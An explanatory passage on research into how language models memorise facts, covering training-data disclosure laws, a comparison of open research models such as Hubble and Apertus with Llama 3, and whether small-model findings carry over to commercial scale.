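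EU and California law now require closed developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not the data itself. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required a summary of training content for new general-purpose models since August 2025. California's AB 2013 has required a high-level summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems since January 2026. A researcher can learn from such a summary that a company used Wikipedia, but not how often a sentence about someone's birthplace appeared in training, or when.

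### The gap in scale

Researchers who want to know exactly what a model has read have mostly had to use models trained on far less text than commercial ones:

| Model | Largest size (billion weights) | Training tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and Pawelczyk's retrained OLMo-2 | 1.5 | 210 billion | Public |
| Hubble | 8 | 500 billion | Public |
| Apertus | 70 | 15 trillion | Public |
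| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 trillion | Private |

Hubble's larger model has as many weights as the Llama 3 model in the Lamini experiment but was trained on a thirtieth of the text, or about 63 tokens per weight compared with nearly 1,900.

Apertus closes the gap in tokens, but its developers trained it to avoid reciting text. They used the "Goldfish" objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model can't learn a passage in full. They report that this strongly suppresses verbatim recall, even after 128 exposures. If the omitted token is the answer to a question, the model may never learn the fact from identical copies of a passage, though it might from a reworded one. Apertus is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary model of its size memorises.

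Researchers can inspect Apertus's data and checkpoints, but few outsiders could retrain the 70-billion-weight model with the usual training objective. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations, some 260 times as many as for the largest Hubble model.

The evidence that findings from small models carry over to commercial ones is that they have often recurred in other models. A model with 124 million weights trained on biographies and the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 both failed on reversed questions. Varied wording helped models trained from scratch, and also pretrained models with 8 billion weights. The explanations for both effects depend on next-token prediction, which commercial models also learn in pretraining.

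The numbers are less likely to hold at larger scales. In Hubble, 16 copies of a biography had a weaker effect when the corpus was five times as large. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 16 copies among 500 billion tokens would correspond to 480 among 15 trillion. This estimate extrapolates from two corpus sizes, though, and larger models learn more from each exposure, which would lower the number.

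The other text in the corpus may matter even more than the corpus's size. Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed most questions about fixed biographies, but answered most of them when its pretraining included questions about other people. Without knowing how many questions and rewordings a commercial corpus contains, an outsider can't tell which result is closer to how the commercial model would behave.
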